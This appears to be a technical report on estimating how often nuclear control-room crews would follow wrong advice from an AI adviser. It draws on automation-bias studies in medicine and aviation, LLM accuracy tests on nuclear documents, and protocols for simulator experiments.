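Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the model's reasoning as without it, which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. Part of the gain may have come from the model being right more often when it reasoned. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant.

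These rates overstate the model's influence, because they count a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone as following the model. They also depend on very few errors, since 20% of 20 cases is four wrong diagnoses. The list format had seven wrong diagnoses, not all the same ones, so its much higher rate may partly reflect harder cases. That rate is still relevant because Cho and Lee's nuclear display also lists possible diagnoses.

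Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some readers may have chosen a wrong rating other than the one suggested, so the wrong-follow rate was at most about 80% for the inexperienced group and 55% for the very experienced group.

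*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first-choice diagnosis in this group was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who received only correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points.

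The published summary gives no wrong-follow rate, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If the errors had no effect on the three clean cases, the difference in the other three was twice the overall difference, or about 29 to 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice, perhaps 41 to 52 points. The trial had no unaided group, so part of the difference is the loss of good advice.

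*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial that tried to reduce automation bias. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that were wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A plant could copy the idea, but the light helps only where the other models do not share the advising model's mistake.

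Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study, which Stein cites, did include a comparison with unaided clinicians. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI and 11.3 points less accurate with a systematically biased model. If every biased prediction was wrong, about 15% of the clinicians who would have been right alone switched to a wrong answer (11.3 divided by 73.0). Explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not significant.

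| Source and people | How often the advice was wrong | Wrong-follow rate or nearest equivalent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | 6 wrong directives and 6 silences in 100 events | 65% | Unaided group: 16 errors in 100 events, against 11 with the aid |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists, single diagnosis | 25% of cases | 25–31% | Unaided group: 5.0 points less accurate, not significant |
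| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists, diagnosis with reasoning | 20% of cases | 30% | Unaided group: 12.2 points less accurate |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists, list of five | 35% of cases, for the first entry | 63–80% | Unaided group: 2.5 points less accurate, not significant |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion*, radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 right | At most 55–80% | No unaided group; 18–20% of ratings wrong when advice was right |
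| The trial in Pakistan, AI-trained doctors | 3 of 6 cases | About 29–37%, inferred | No unaided group; the control group had correct advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues, in McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians | Not given | About 15% switched, inferred | Unaided accuracy of 73.0% |

There is less evidence from routine care. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases, so later checks seem to have stopped some of the accepted errors.

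*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and they take this as evidence against wholesale copying. But the result does not measure how often doctors follow wrong suggestions, because they could follow one occasionally without changing the general character of their notes.

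### Figures that are easy to misuse

Several published percentages look like wrong-follow rates but have a different denominator. Stein reports that clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated guidance in 6% to 11% of cases. If those are shares of all consultations, they already include how often the advice was wrong, so they resemble a × f in the formula. An analyst who entered them as f would count the rate of wrong advice, a, twice.

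*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites earlier reviews in which people who follow erroneous AI advice are 26% more likely to decide wrongly. This increase is relative, so if the unaided error rate were 10%, it would rise to 12.6%. The figure does not mean that people followed 26% of the wrong advice.

Skitka and colleagues are also cited as finding that participants missed 55% of events and followed wrong directives nearly 100% of the time. Skitka's experiment with students found rates of 41% and 65%. The higher figures may come from the study of pilots, since the figure of nearly 100% matches Aviation Today's account of that study. Analysts should take rates from the original study and record who the participants were.

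### Joint performance and unaided skill

A person with an AI system can do worse than the AI alone, though designers often assume otherwise. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases each. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model must either have ignored or rejected much of what it got right, which in HRA terms is a high correct-override rate, or have failed to ask it the right questions.

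In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, participants were right on 88.7% of events with an aid that was right on 88%. One trial and one laboratory task are too little evidence to tell which pattern is more common, but they are enough to rule out using an adviser's accuracy to estimate the accuracy of a crew working with it.

The nearest measurement of the loss of unaided skill comes from students. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a Wharton study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but scored 17% worse than others in exams without it. The result is relevant to trainee operators who learn on simulators with a built-in AI assistant, but it is weak evidence about a crew with ten years of experience, because it measures skill that people never acquired rather than skill that experts lost. Stein argues that unexercised skills decay but gives no rate. Plants would therefore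 have to measure the change in the unaided HEP themselves.

### Whether control room crews would follow wrong advice less often

Most participants in these studies worked alone and without a procedure, and nobody came to harm if they were wrong. Control room operators have colleagues, a procedure and instruments that may contradict the adviser. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports that people relied less on a wrong recommender system when they had the information it had used. Similarly, the bias in Skitka's nuclear scenario disappeared when the gauges were as visible as the computer's message.

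Licensed operators are also personally accountable for what they do. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But accountability that the experimenters imposed had no significant effect, so requiring operators to sign a form may not help.

A plant would install only an adviser that is nearly always right, and operators could then come to check it less, which Stein calls learned carelessness. In the clinical studies the advice was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, often enough for doctors to notice and become wary. Skitka's participants who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them. Noticing the errors could have made them wary, or they could have found more errors because they were already checking the gauges.

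Procedures may also be less of a safeguard when a computer runs them. Aviation Today mentions another simulator study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, which the account implies was wrong, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist sensed the aircraft's state automatically. A computerised nuclear procedure that uses the same data as the AI adviser could mislead operators in a similar way.

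None of these studies tested a full crew using an emergency procedure and a highly reliable adviser, so it is unknown whether the rate in a control room would be higher or lower than the clinical rates. An analyst should not assume a lower rate merely because a control room has more checks.

### Borrowing a rate step by step

The analyst first chooses a study that counted responses to wrong advice separately and presented advice in the format the planned adviser will use. Format takes priority because it made the largest difference among the radiologists. For an adviser that names one steam generator and gives its reasons, the closest match is the 30% from Spitzer and colleagues.

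The next step is to convert the rate to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A rate of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying the odds and then converting back to a rate keeps the result between 0 and 1, whereas doubling a rate of 0.60 directly would give an impossible 1.20.

The analyst then compares the study with the control room on seven features and judges how far each difference could lower or raise the odds. An eighth row covers the uncertainty in the study itself. The factors below are illustrative judgements.

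| Feature | Radiologists | Control room crew | Could divide the odds by | Could multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the study | Four wrong diagnoses | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Task | Fixed description and scan | Many changing readings | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expertise | 13.6 years' experience on average | Licensed, with regular simulator training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time available | No unfolding emergency | Minutes, in a developing accident | 1 | 2 |
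| Crew checking | None | Several people | 3 | 1 |
| Procedures | None | Step-by-step, possibly computerised | 3 | 1.5 |
| Consequence of error | None | Possible release of radioactivity | 2 | 1 |
| Frequency of wrong advice | 20% | 5% or less | 1 | 4 |

Some of the factors can be checked against data. Dividing the odds by 3 for crew checking would lower the rate from 30% to 12.5%, meaning colleagues catch a little over half of the errors. That is close to the HuREX estimate for information errors but more than Skitka's experiment supports, since pairs there caught no more errors than students working alone. Multiplying the odds by 4 for rare failures would raise the rate to 63%, near the 65% in Skitka's experiment, where 6% of events brought a wrong directive. The factor for time is mostly a guess. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*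 notes that most randomised studies of language model support in diagnosis used static cases or structured tasks, so medicine offers little evidence on advice given while a situation is still developing.

If every difference acted in the same direction, the factors would multiply to 61 downwards and 41 upwards, giving a wrong-follow rate between 0.7% and 95%. That is unlikely if the differences are independent. A common rough method is to take the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the factors, separately for each direction, and convert the result back to a factor. This gives combined factors of about 6.3 downwards and 5.8 upwards, which put the odds between 0.068 and 2.5 and the wrong-follow rate between about 6% and 71%. The true range is probably somewhat wider because crew checking and procedures overlap.

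Whether so wide a range is useful depends on how often the adviser is wrong. With the worked example's other values, including an unaided HEP of 0.01, an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time gives an HEP of 0.0017 at the bottom of the range and 0.0081 at the top, so it helps in both cases. An adviser that is wrong 5% of the time gives 0.0046 at the bottom and 0.037 at the top, so it could halve the crew's errors or nearly quadruple them. That adviser breaks even at a wrong-follow rate of 17%, well inside the range, so only a measurement on crews could settle whether to install it.

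The borrowed range is still a placeholder because its factors are judgements. However, a reviewer can dispute a single row and recalculate the result, which is not possible with a bare guess. The range can also serve as the prior distribution when simulator data become available.

### Review of safety documents

The same procedure produces different results for engineers and regulators who use AI to review safety documents. They have more time and several layers of review, and they must write down their reasons. Stein accepts that this helps but argues that slow review has its own risks. Reviewers get used to a reliable tool over months and are tempted to let it read long technical submissions for them. Their manual skills fade, and each person assumes that someone else has checked.

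Dependence between reviewers can remove most of the benefit of having several layers of review. Suppose that each of three reviewers, working alone, would miss an AI error 30% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases. If the second and third are influenced by the reviewer before them, at the level SPAR-H calls high dependence, each has a 65% chance of missing an error that the previous reviewer missed, and all three miss it in about 13% of cases.

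Stein acknowledges that his evidence for the slow setting is indirect, because few regulators use AI in this way yet. He infers habituation over months from aviation and medical studies, most of which lasted hours. But his main remedy follows from the arithmetic. For findings that matter to safety, he proposes that a qualified reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's output, which restores the independence that the extra layers are supposed to provide. He also proposes that organisations occasionally insert deliberate errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The share they miss would be a wrong-follow rate for document review, measured on the people who do the work. Repeating the test often enough would show whether their vigilance is declining.

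## Measuring how often the AI is wrong on nuclear tasks

Engineers can measure the probability (a) that the advice is wrong before involving any crews. If a is low enough, the adviser helps at every wrong-follow rate in the borrowed range, and measuring how crews respond becomes less urgent.

### Building a test set

The test has to match the human failure event that its result will be used for. The task definition has to be specific enough for an examiner to mark the answer right or wrong, such as "names the ruptured steam generator within five minutes of the reactor trip, at full power, from signals available in the control room"; "diagnoses tube ruptures" is too loose. The definition also has to list the plant states it covers, since the result does not apply to any others.

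*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) puts this distinction into a four-level scale. At level 2, developers know how the system performs on a task similar to the intended one. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the intended task, with at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measurements of how well people do their own task with the system. For a control room adviser, a good score on questions about regulatory documents reaches level 2 at most. A measured value of *a* belongs at level 3, and level 4 also requires measuring how well crews perform with the adviser.

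A simulator supplies cases with known answers, because the engineers who set up the run choose which tube breaks. They can also vary the generator, the size of the leak and the reactor's power. They should give the adviser only the readings available up to the moment of the question, since a diagnosis that is easy after ten minutes may be impossible after two. They should also time the answers. In one Idaho National Laboratory test, the most accurate type of model took about eight minutes per question, slightly longer than the median diagnosis time of the Korean crews in HuREX.

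Many of the cases should be hard ones of the kind an ATHEANA search finds, such as a failed radiation monitor, a level gauge that reads high, or ruptures in two generators at once. Some cases should lack the information needed for an answer. For AI-assisted HRA work, Hildebrandt recommends test cases that leave out a necessary document, so that the right output is a report of the gap. The control room equivalent is a case set early in a rupture, before the readings show which generator is affected. The adviser should then report that the evidence is insufficient, and naming a generator should count as an error even if the guess turns out to be correct.

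Each case needs several runs, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, as *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* notes. Suppose two advisers are both wrong in 10% of runs, but one always fails on the same tenth of the cases while the other fails at random on any case. Taking the majority answer from three runs would cut the second adviser's error rate to 2.8% but would not reduce the first's. Repeated runs are still no substitute for varied cases, because running 50 cases ten times each does not produce 500 independent cases.

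### Grading the answers

Marking an adviser's output only as right or wrong loses information needed for the PSA. The table gives a suggested way to count that output in the tube rupture test.

| Output | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Names the ruptured generator, on sound evidence | Right |
| Names the ruptured generator but cites a wrong reading or document | Right, with a separate count of unsound reasons |
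| Names an intact generator | Wrong, in the most serious grade, because isolating it leaves the leak open |
| Reports a less severe fault | Wrong, graded by the delay it could cause |
| Names a generator when the evidence cannot settle the question | Wrong |
| Reports insufficient evidence, correctly | Right |
| Reports insufficient evidence when there is enough, or answers too late | Silent failure to advise |

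The second row matters more than it may seem. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, tested whether LLMs could find facts for a licence amendment request, the application a US plant makes before a change such as a power increase. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. They describe four types of failure, each with an example:

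- the software retrieved the wrong document, and the model replied that it did not know;
- the model gave the right pressure but cited a table that does not contain it, repeating a mistake in the source;
- the model ignored irrelevant passages and answered correctly from its training;
- the model correctly answered that a spray system lowers pressure, but expanded the abbreviation for a main steam line break as "Minor Stationary Leak".

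An examiner who marked only the main answer would record three right answers and one refusal. In a control room, a false reason given for a right diagnosis could cause the crew to lose time or learn to distrust the AI adviser.

The same researchers asked five AI systems for the design pressure of the containment building at six plants or units. This is the pressure the building is designed to withstand, so an answer that is too high overstates the safety margin. The table sorts the published answers by the direction of the error.

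| System | Right, out of 6 | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high with deep research | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-pro with deep research | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-pro | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| o3-mini-high | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AiVA, Idaho's in-house assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last three systems have the same score, but their errors differ in seriousness. AiVA gave 60 pounds per square inch for Braidwood, where the true figure is 50, while o3-mini-high gave 60 for Oconee, where it is 59. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the scores are poor evidence of how current systems perform. The perfect score was weak evidence even then, because six right answers out of six are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%.

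### What the existing tests cover

Nuclear question sets already exist. In 2023, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published NuclearQA, a set of 100 expert-written questions that test language models on nuclear knowledge. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes a later workshop where participants tried models on 14 research problems in fission and fusion and recorded successes and failures.

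Mapes and colleagues also built a larger test automatically. One LLM extracted three facts from each page of a 150-page licence application and turned them into 450 questions. Other models answered the questions, and a separate LLM graded each answer from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the original fact. AiVA had the highest average score, 58.7, compared with 5 for repeating the question as the answer.

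The grader gave partial credit, so a score of 58.7 does not mean that 41.3% of the answers were wrong. In the illustration of the method, an answer that adds an edition year missing from the reference fact gets 95, though a wrong edition would matter in a licence application. Some questions may also have been unfair. The example question asks which standard a flow meter calculation uses without naming the plant, and the model answers with what is "typically" the case.

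The models had probably seen the application during training, since all such documents are public. Mapes and colleagues argue that the low scores rule out memorisation as a serious problem. The scores show that the models had not memorised everything, but some of the right answers could still have come from memory. Using simulator runs made for the test and kept from the developers avoids this problem.

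A test of facts can also miss failures in carrying out a task. When Hildebrandt and Arigi had Claude Opus 4.1 write the tube rupture analysis mentioned earlier, the model produced realistic procedures and plant responses, and it would probably have scored well on a quiz of nuclear facts. But the two expert reviewers found that it had skipped required steps, including the operational narrative and the task analysis. It also rated some performance influencing factors as positive, which the method does not allow, and named "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability. Hildebrandt and Arigi add that two of its pressure setpoints may belong to different plant designs. The review covered only one analysis and did not count right and wrong decisions, so it gives no error rate either.

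*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman et al., 2026) offers a framework for choosing tests. It divides the life of an LLM application into data preparation, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, developers check whether they built the system correctly, whether it works as intended (validation), and how it compares with other versions or systems. Each check has an automated and a human form, which makes 24 categories. Measuring *a* falls under automated validation at deployment, and measuring the wrong-follow rate falls under human validation in the same phase.

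The framework is useful for finding omissions, but it sets no metrics or pass marks, so two developers could follow it and report error rates that can't be compared. The framework's developers also describe tests of a small nuclear language model in which automated scores did not always agree with user-based measures, which is a good reason not to infer the wrong-follow rate from a.

Nuclear AI Wiki's claim that nuclear AI evaluations had produced no empirical data by April 2026 is wrong if taken literally. Idaho had published its results seven months earlier, and Hildebrandt and Arigi describe their 2025 study as empirical evidence. They also call for benchmark datasets for HRA methods, a narrower gap that these tests do not fill. None of the tests described here requires a system to diagnose a fault from changing plant readings, so none supplies a value for the worked example.

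### Why an average score is not the parameter

Errors cluster in hard cases, and a good test set contains far more hard cases than occur at a plant. The average score therefore depends on the mix of cases the examiner chose. The invented figures below show the effect for tube ruptures.

| Plant state | Share of test cases | Share of real ruptures | Advice wrong (a) | Wrong-follow rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
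| One rupture, all instruments working | 50% | 90% | 1% | 0.2 |
| One rupture, radiation monitor failed | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Ruptures in two generators | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.7 |

The adviser is wrong in 16.5% of the test cases, or 3.5% when the cases are weighted by how often each state would occur in the plant. The analyst needs the weighted rate or, better, the three separate rates.

Even the correctly weighted average can mislead, because the conditions that make the adviser wrong also make its mistakes harder to spot. Averaged over all ruptures, f is 0.25, and multiplying it by 3.5% gives a 0.9% chance that the crew follows wrong advice. Multiplying a by f within each state and adding the results gives 2.0%, more than twice as much. A PSA should therefore give each plant state its own branch.

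The wording of a question can also change the answer. The system that got all six containment pressures right gave incorrect answers when Mapes and colleagues added the unit of pressure to the question about Braidwood. Operators under stress will not all phrase a question the same way, so the test should include several versions of each question, some abbreviated or badly worded. An adviser that reads plant data without being asked avoids this source of error, but the format of the data may affect its advice in a similar way.

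Retrieved documents can make a model's answers more or less accurate. In the 450-question test, retrieval lowered AiVA's score from 58.7 to 52.7 with a simple word-matching method and to 46.3 with a search model designed for nuclear documents. It raised the score of a much smaller model from 32.9 to as much as 43.9. In another trial, AiVA found the right design temperature and pressure with one retrieval method and failed with another. When it drafted part of an application for the Farley plant, it gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F without plant documents and 553.8°F with them. The correct value was 541.1°F. The error rate therefore has to be measured for the whole system, including its prompt, search method and document collection, and cannot be inferred from the model's score elsewhere.

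### What to retest after a change

An estimate of an AI's error rate can become obsolete within weeks. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that drafts reactor safety documents, and reviewers judged one chapter an acceptable first draft. The report is dated 27 February 2026, and the cloud service was due to retire GPT-4o, the model behind the tool, on 31 March, which would force a move to GPT-5.1. Users can also change how the tool divides documents into passages, how many passages it retrieves and how relevant they must be, and any of these settings could alter the answers.

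Some nuclear tools are designed to make changing the model easy. RADIANT-LLM, from Texas A&M University, can run with any version of ChatGPT or Gemini, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). This keeps the tool up to date, but with each new model it counts as a different adviser in a PSA.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The whole test set; also the wrong-follow rate if the advice reads differently |
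| New prompt or retrieval settings | The whole test set |
| Revised procedures or other documents | Cases that use them, and cases with no answer |
| Modified plant equipment or instruments | New simulator runs for the affected plant states |
| New display with the same advice | The wrong-follow and correct-override rates, but not a |

The first row is the most expensive. For the radiologists discussed earlier, the format of the advice greatly affected how often they followed wrong diagnoses. A new model that writes more fluently could therefore raise f while lowering a, and repeating the automated test would show only the lower a.

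Boring and colleagues suggest that a slight update to a well-tested model may need only a limited set of tests. This saves effort, but it assumes that someone can recognise a slight update in advance, and the Braidwood question shows how small a change can matter. Automated cases take little effort to run, so it is safer to repeat them all and keep the limited approach for tests with people.

Engineers should then compare the two versions case by case. If an update corrects 12 answers out of 200 but makes 8 previously correct ones wrong, the score rises by two percentage points, but crews now face eight errors they have never seen. Hildebrandt recommends recording the model version and source documents behind each analysis. This record would also show which version an error rate describes.

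US plants already control changes under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which sets out what a plant may change without the NRC's prior approval. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 3* lists the rule among the features of nuclear operation that affect AI design. A plant could also run its own copy of a model, which no supplier could retire. However, local models scored lower in the Idaho tests, where the best averaged at most 49.8, compared with 58.7 for the cloud-based AiVA. Idaho limited its local models to a size it could train efficiently, so the difference may be smaller for a plant with better hardware.

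### Whether 94% is good enough

Bye's objection to 94% accuracy, mentioned earlier, loosely compares it with a required failure rate of "10E-6". Strictly, that means one in 100,000, though he presumably means one in a million. He cites no source for the 94% or the failure rate. He also does not say whether the failure rate is per hour, per year or per demand, and a 6% error rate per recommendation is not directly comparable with a rate per year.

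Converting them to the same unit narrows the gap. With the invented rupture frequency of once in 500 reactor-years, an adviser that is wrong 6% of the time would give wrong advice during a rupture once in about 8,300 reactor-years. If crews followed 30% of that advice, they would act on it once in about 28,000 reactor-years. Several other things would still have to fail before the core was damaged. The main reply to Bye's objection is therefore that an adviser is one layer among several. Bye accepts a version of this reply, writing that where parallel systems exist, the safety claim may rest on the traditional ones and not on the AI.

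The reply does not make 94% accuracy acceptable. With the other values in the worked example, an adviser that is right 94% of the time would raise the crew's human error probability (HEP) from 0.01 to about 0.019. To avoid raising the HEP, it would have to be right 97.1% of the time, or 99.7% on an easier task with an unaided HEP of 0.001. But requiring an error rate of one in a million would be excessive for this purpose. Cutting the adviser's error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the HEP only from 0.0013 to 0.0010, because nearly all the remaining errors come from crews that reject correct advice. Demonstrating the lower rate with 95% confidence would also take about three million independent cases without an error.

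Some designs limit what the LLM does. Nuclear AI Wiki recommends fixed rules for decisions that depend on a threshold. In the Argonne tool that Enlit describes, the LLM only explains the diagnosis. Such a tool has two error rates to measure, how often the diagnosis is wrong and how often the explanation misstates it. If these rates were 1% and 2% and the errors were independent, about 3% of the messages reaching the crew would be wrong.

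A second LLM, like a second human reviewer, adds little as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. AiVA got four of the six containment pressures wrong, and o1-pro gave exactly the same wrong figure for three of those four. Anyone who had used o1-pro to check AiVA would have taken those three figures as confirmed.

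## Designing a simulator study in which the AI sometimes gives wrong advice

The protocol below measures how often participants follow wrong advice (the wrong-follow rate) when an AI adviser tells them which steam generator is ruptured. It starts with students, ends with full crews, and compares five conditions, including one with no adviser.

### Three stages, from students to full crews

Few organisations can afford many sessions with licensed crews on a full-scope simulator. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers have to pay for the simulator and a large number of operators, find plant experts to prepare scenarios and catalogue results, and persuade utilities to release some of the data. Changing a display on a full-scope simulator is also difficult. Park and colleagues use simplified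 simulators to complement, not replace, full-scope studies, and a study of AI advice can divide the work in a similar way.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a simplified simulator | Which displays help people reject wrong advice; how the wrong-follow rate changes with the adviser's error rate | The rate for licensed operators |
| Single licensed operators on part of a task | The rate for one operator, and detection times | Whether colleagues catch the mistake |
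| Full crews on a full-scope simulator | The rate for a crew, recovery by colleagues, and whether the crew isolates the right generator in time | Small differences between displays, because few crews take part; effects that build up over months |

Testing with students is the cheapest way to eliminate weak designs. Cho and Lee note that AI models diagnose plant states well but that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators, so there are many designs to test. KAERI's Compact Nuclear Simulator suits these tests better than the Rancor microworld, which does not include a diagnosis.

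Students should learn to diagnose the fault by hand before they see the adviser, because otherwise they have no grounds for rejecting a wrong diagnosis. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes an experiment that followed this rule, using a simulated spacecraft life support system. Students practised for about four hours on the first day and took part only if they passed a test on the second.

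Single operators can work with a scripted supervisor, as in the NRC's method. Researchers should repeat some of the student trials with these operators. If students followed 40% of the wrong recommendations and operators followed 25% on identical trials, the students' odds of following a wrong recommendation would be twice the operators'. Researchers could then use that factor of 2 to convert other student results for similar displays.

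Boring and colleagues distinguish formative evaluation, done while designers are still changing a system, from summative evaluation of the finished design. They suggest qualitative methods early, such as asking operators to think aloud, and objective measures later, such as completion rates and times. Thinking aloud might make operators check more carefully, so it is best left out of sessions used to measure error rates.

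Hildebrandt proposes a different order. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Capability Gradient* lists eight levels of prototype, each of which keeps everything from the level before:

- L0 tests existing models on nuclear questions;
- L1 runs a model locally, cut off from outside networks;
- L2 adds document retrieval and a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts;
- L3 lets the model query plant databases and other external systems;
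- L4 connects it to physics codes that simulate heat and water flow in the plant;
- L5 gives it memory and continuous monitoring;
- L6 uses several AI agents together;
- L7 has operators work with the system in a simulator.

This order suits measuring a, the adviser's error rate, because it shows what each added component contributes, but it leaves operators until the end. If crews at L7 followed nearly all wrong advice because of the way the display presented it, the developers would have to redesign a system they had already built. Experimenters can measure f, the wrong-follow rate, without a working AI by writing the advice beforehand and displaying it on cue, so the student stage can begin alongside L0. Single operators could take part from about L4, when the prototype starts to make its own errors on simulated ruptures, and full crews at L7. The wiki allows 6 to 12 months for the whole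 sequence, which looks short given the obstacles to full-scope studies.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What the crew receives | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Unaided HEP (h) |
| Right advice | The name of the ruptured generator, with reasons | Correct-override rate (o), and any gain in speed |
| Wrong advice | The name of an intact generator, with plausible reasons | Wrong-follow rate (f), detection time and recovery |
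| Silence | No message, although one was due | Error rate when the adviser fails to speak |
| Own diagnosis first | Right or wrong advice, after the crew has entered its own diagnosis | How often crews change their minds, and whether this order lowers f |

The plant has to behave identically in all five conditions. If the adviser is wrong because the radiation monitor on the ruptured generator is out of service, the monitor has to be out of service for the unaided crews too. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the missing reading.

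The unaided group is indispensable because some crews would choose the wrong generator without any advice. Suppose that 9 of 20 crews with wrong advice isolate the intact generator it names, and that 5 of 20 unaided crews isolate the same one. Without the unaided group, the researchers would blame the adviser for all nine errors. With it, they can estimate the share of otherwise successful crews that the advice misled:

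(w − u) / (1 − u)

The error rate is w = 0.45 with wrong advice and u = 0.25 without advice, so the share is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 27%. This assumes that wrong advice never prevents a crew from making a mistake.

The PSA needs the full 45%, because that is how often crews fail after wrong advice. But an analyst who entered 45% as f, and the unaided 25% as the error rate after rejection, would count the unaided errors twice and get a failure rate of 59%. The researchers avoid this by recording what the 11 crews that rejected the advice did next.

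In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) included a group that diagnosed faults without an aid, so they could show that their aids improved performance even though they misled some users. They also describe a study of aircraft icing in which two kinds of aid helped pilots make more correct decisions when the information was accurate, but pilots with the aids did worse than unaided pilots when it was inaccurate.

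Wrong advice has to be plausible. In a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but not obviously so. For a tube rupture, the best wrong advice to use is errors the adviser made in tests without crews. If the experimenters write any wrong advice themselves, it should match the correct advice in length, detail and stated confidence.

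The six radiologists in that study read the same 200 examinations in every condition, with at least a month between sessions so that they would forget the cases. A crew would probably remember a tube rupture for longer than a month, so each crew should face the critical scenario in only one condition, chosen at random.

The study needs a separate condition in which the AI fails to raise an alarm, because learning to cope with missed alarms may not protect people from wrong advice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants, some of whom experienced missed alarms while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer errors of omission, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

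If crews enter their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, experimenters can distinguish a crew that the AI misled from one that was already wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) records the user's own decision before showing the AI's, then calculates a switch rate, which is how often users adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own. However, committing to a diagnosis first also changes how people treat the advice, which is why Stein recommends it as a safeguard. The results therefore do not describe crews that see the advice immediately. Entering a diagnosis also takes time, which the experimenters should measure.

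### Why wrong advice has to be rare

A precise estimate of f requires many wrong recommendations, but a plant would install only an adviser that is seldom wrong. Laboratory studies usually favour precision and make the AI wrong often. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), for example, three of the simulated AI's eight suggestions were not the best choice. The study gave participants no feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy, so that changes in trust would not affect the results. A control room study cannot withhold feedback, because a crew that isolates the wrong generator can see that the leak continues.

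*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems when they had heard or seen that those systems were more accurate. It adds that these experiments used fixed formats, and that nobody knows how people adjust their reliance over repeated conversations with an AI. An AI adviser that operators can question therefore needs to be tested separately.

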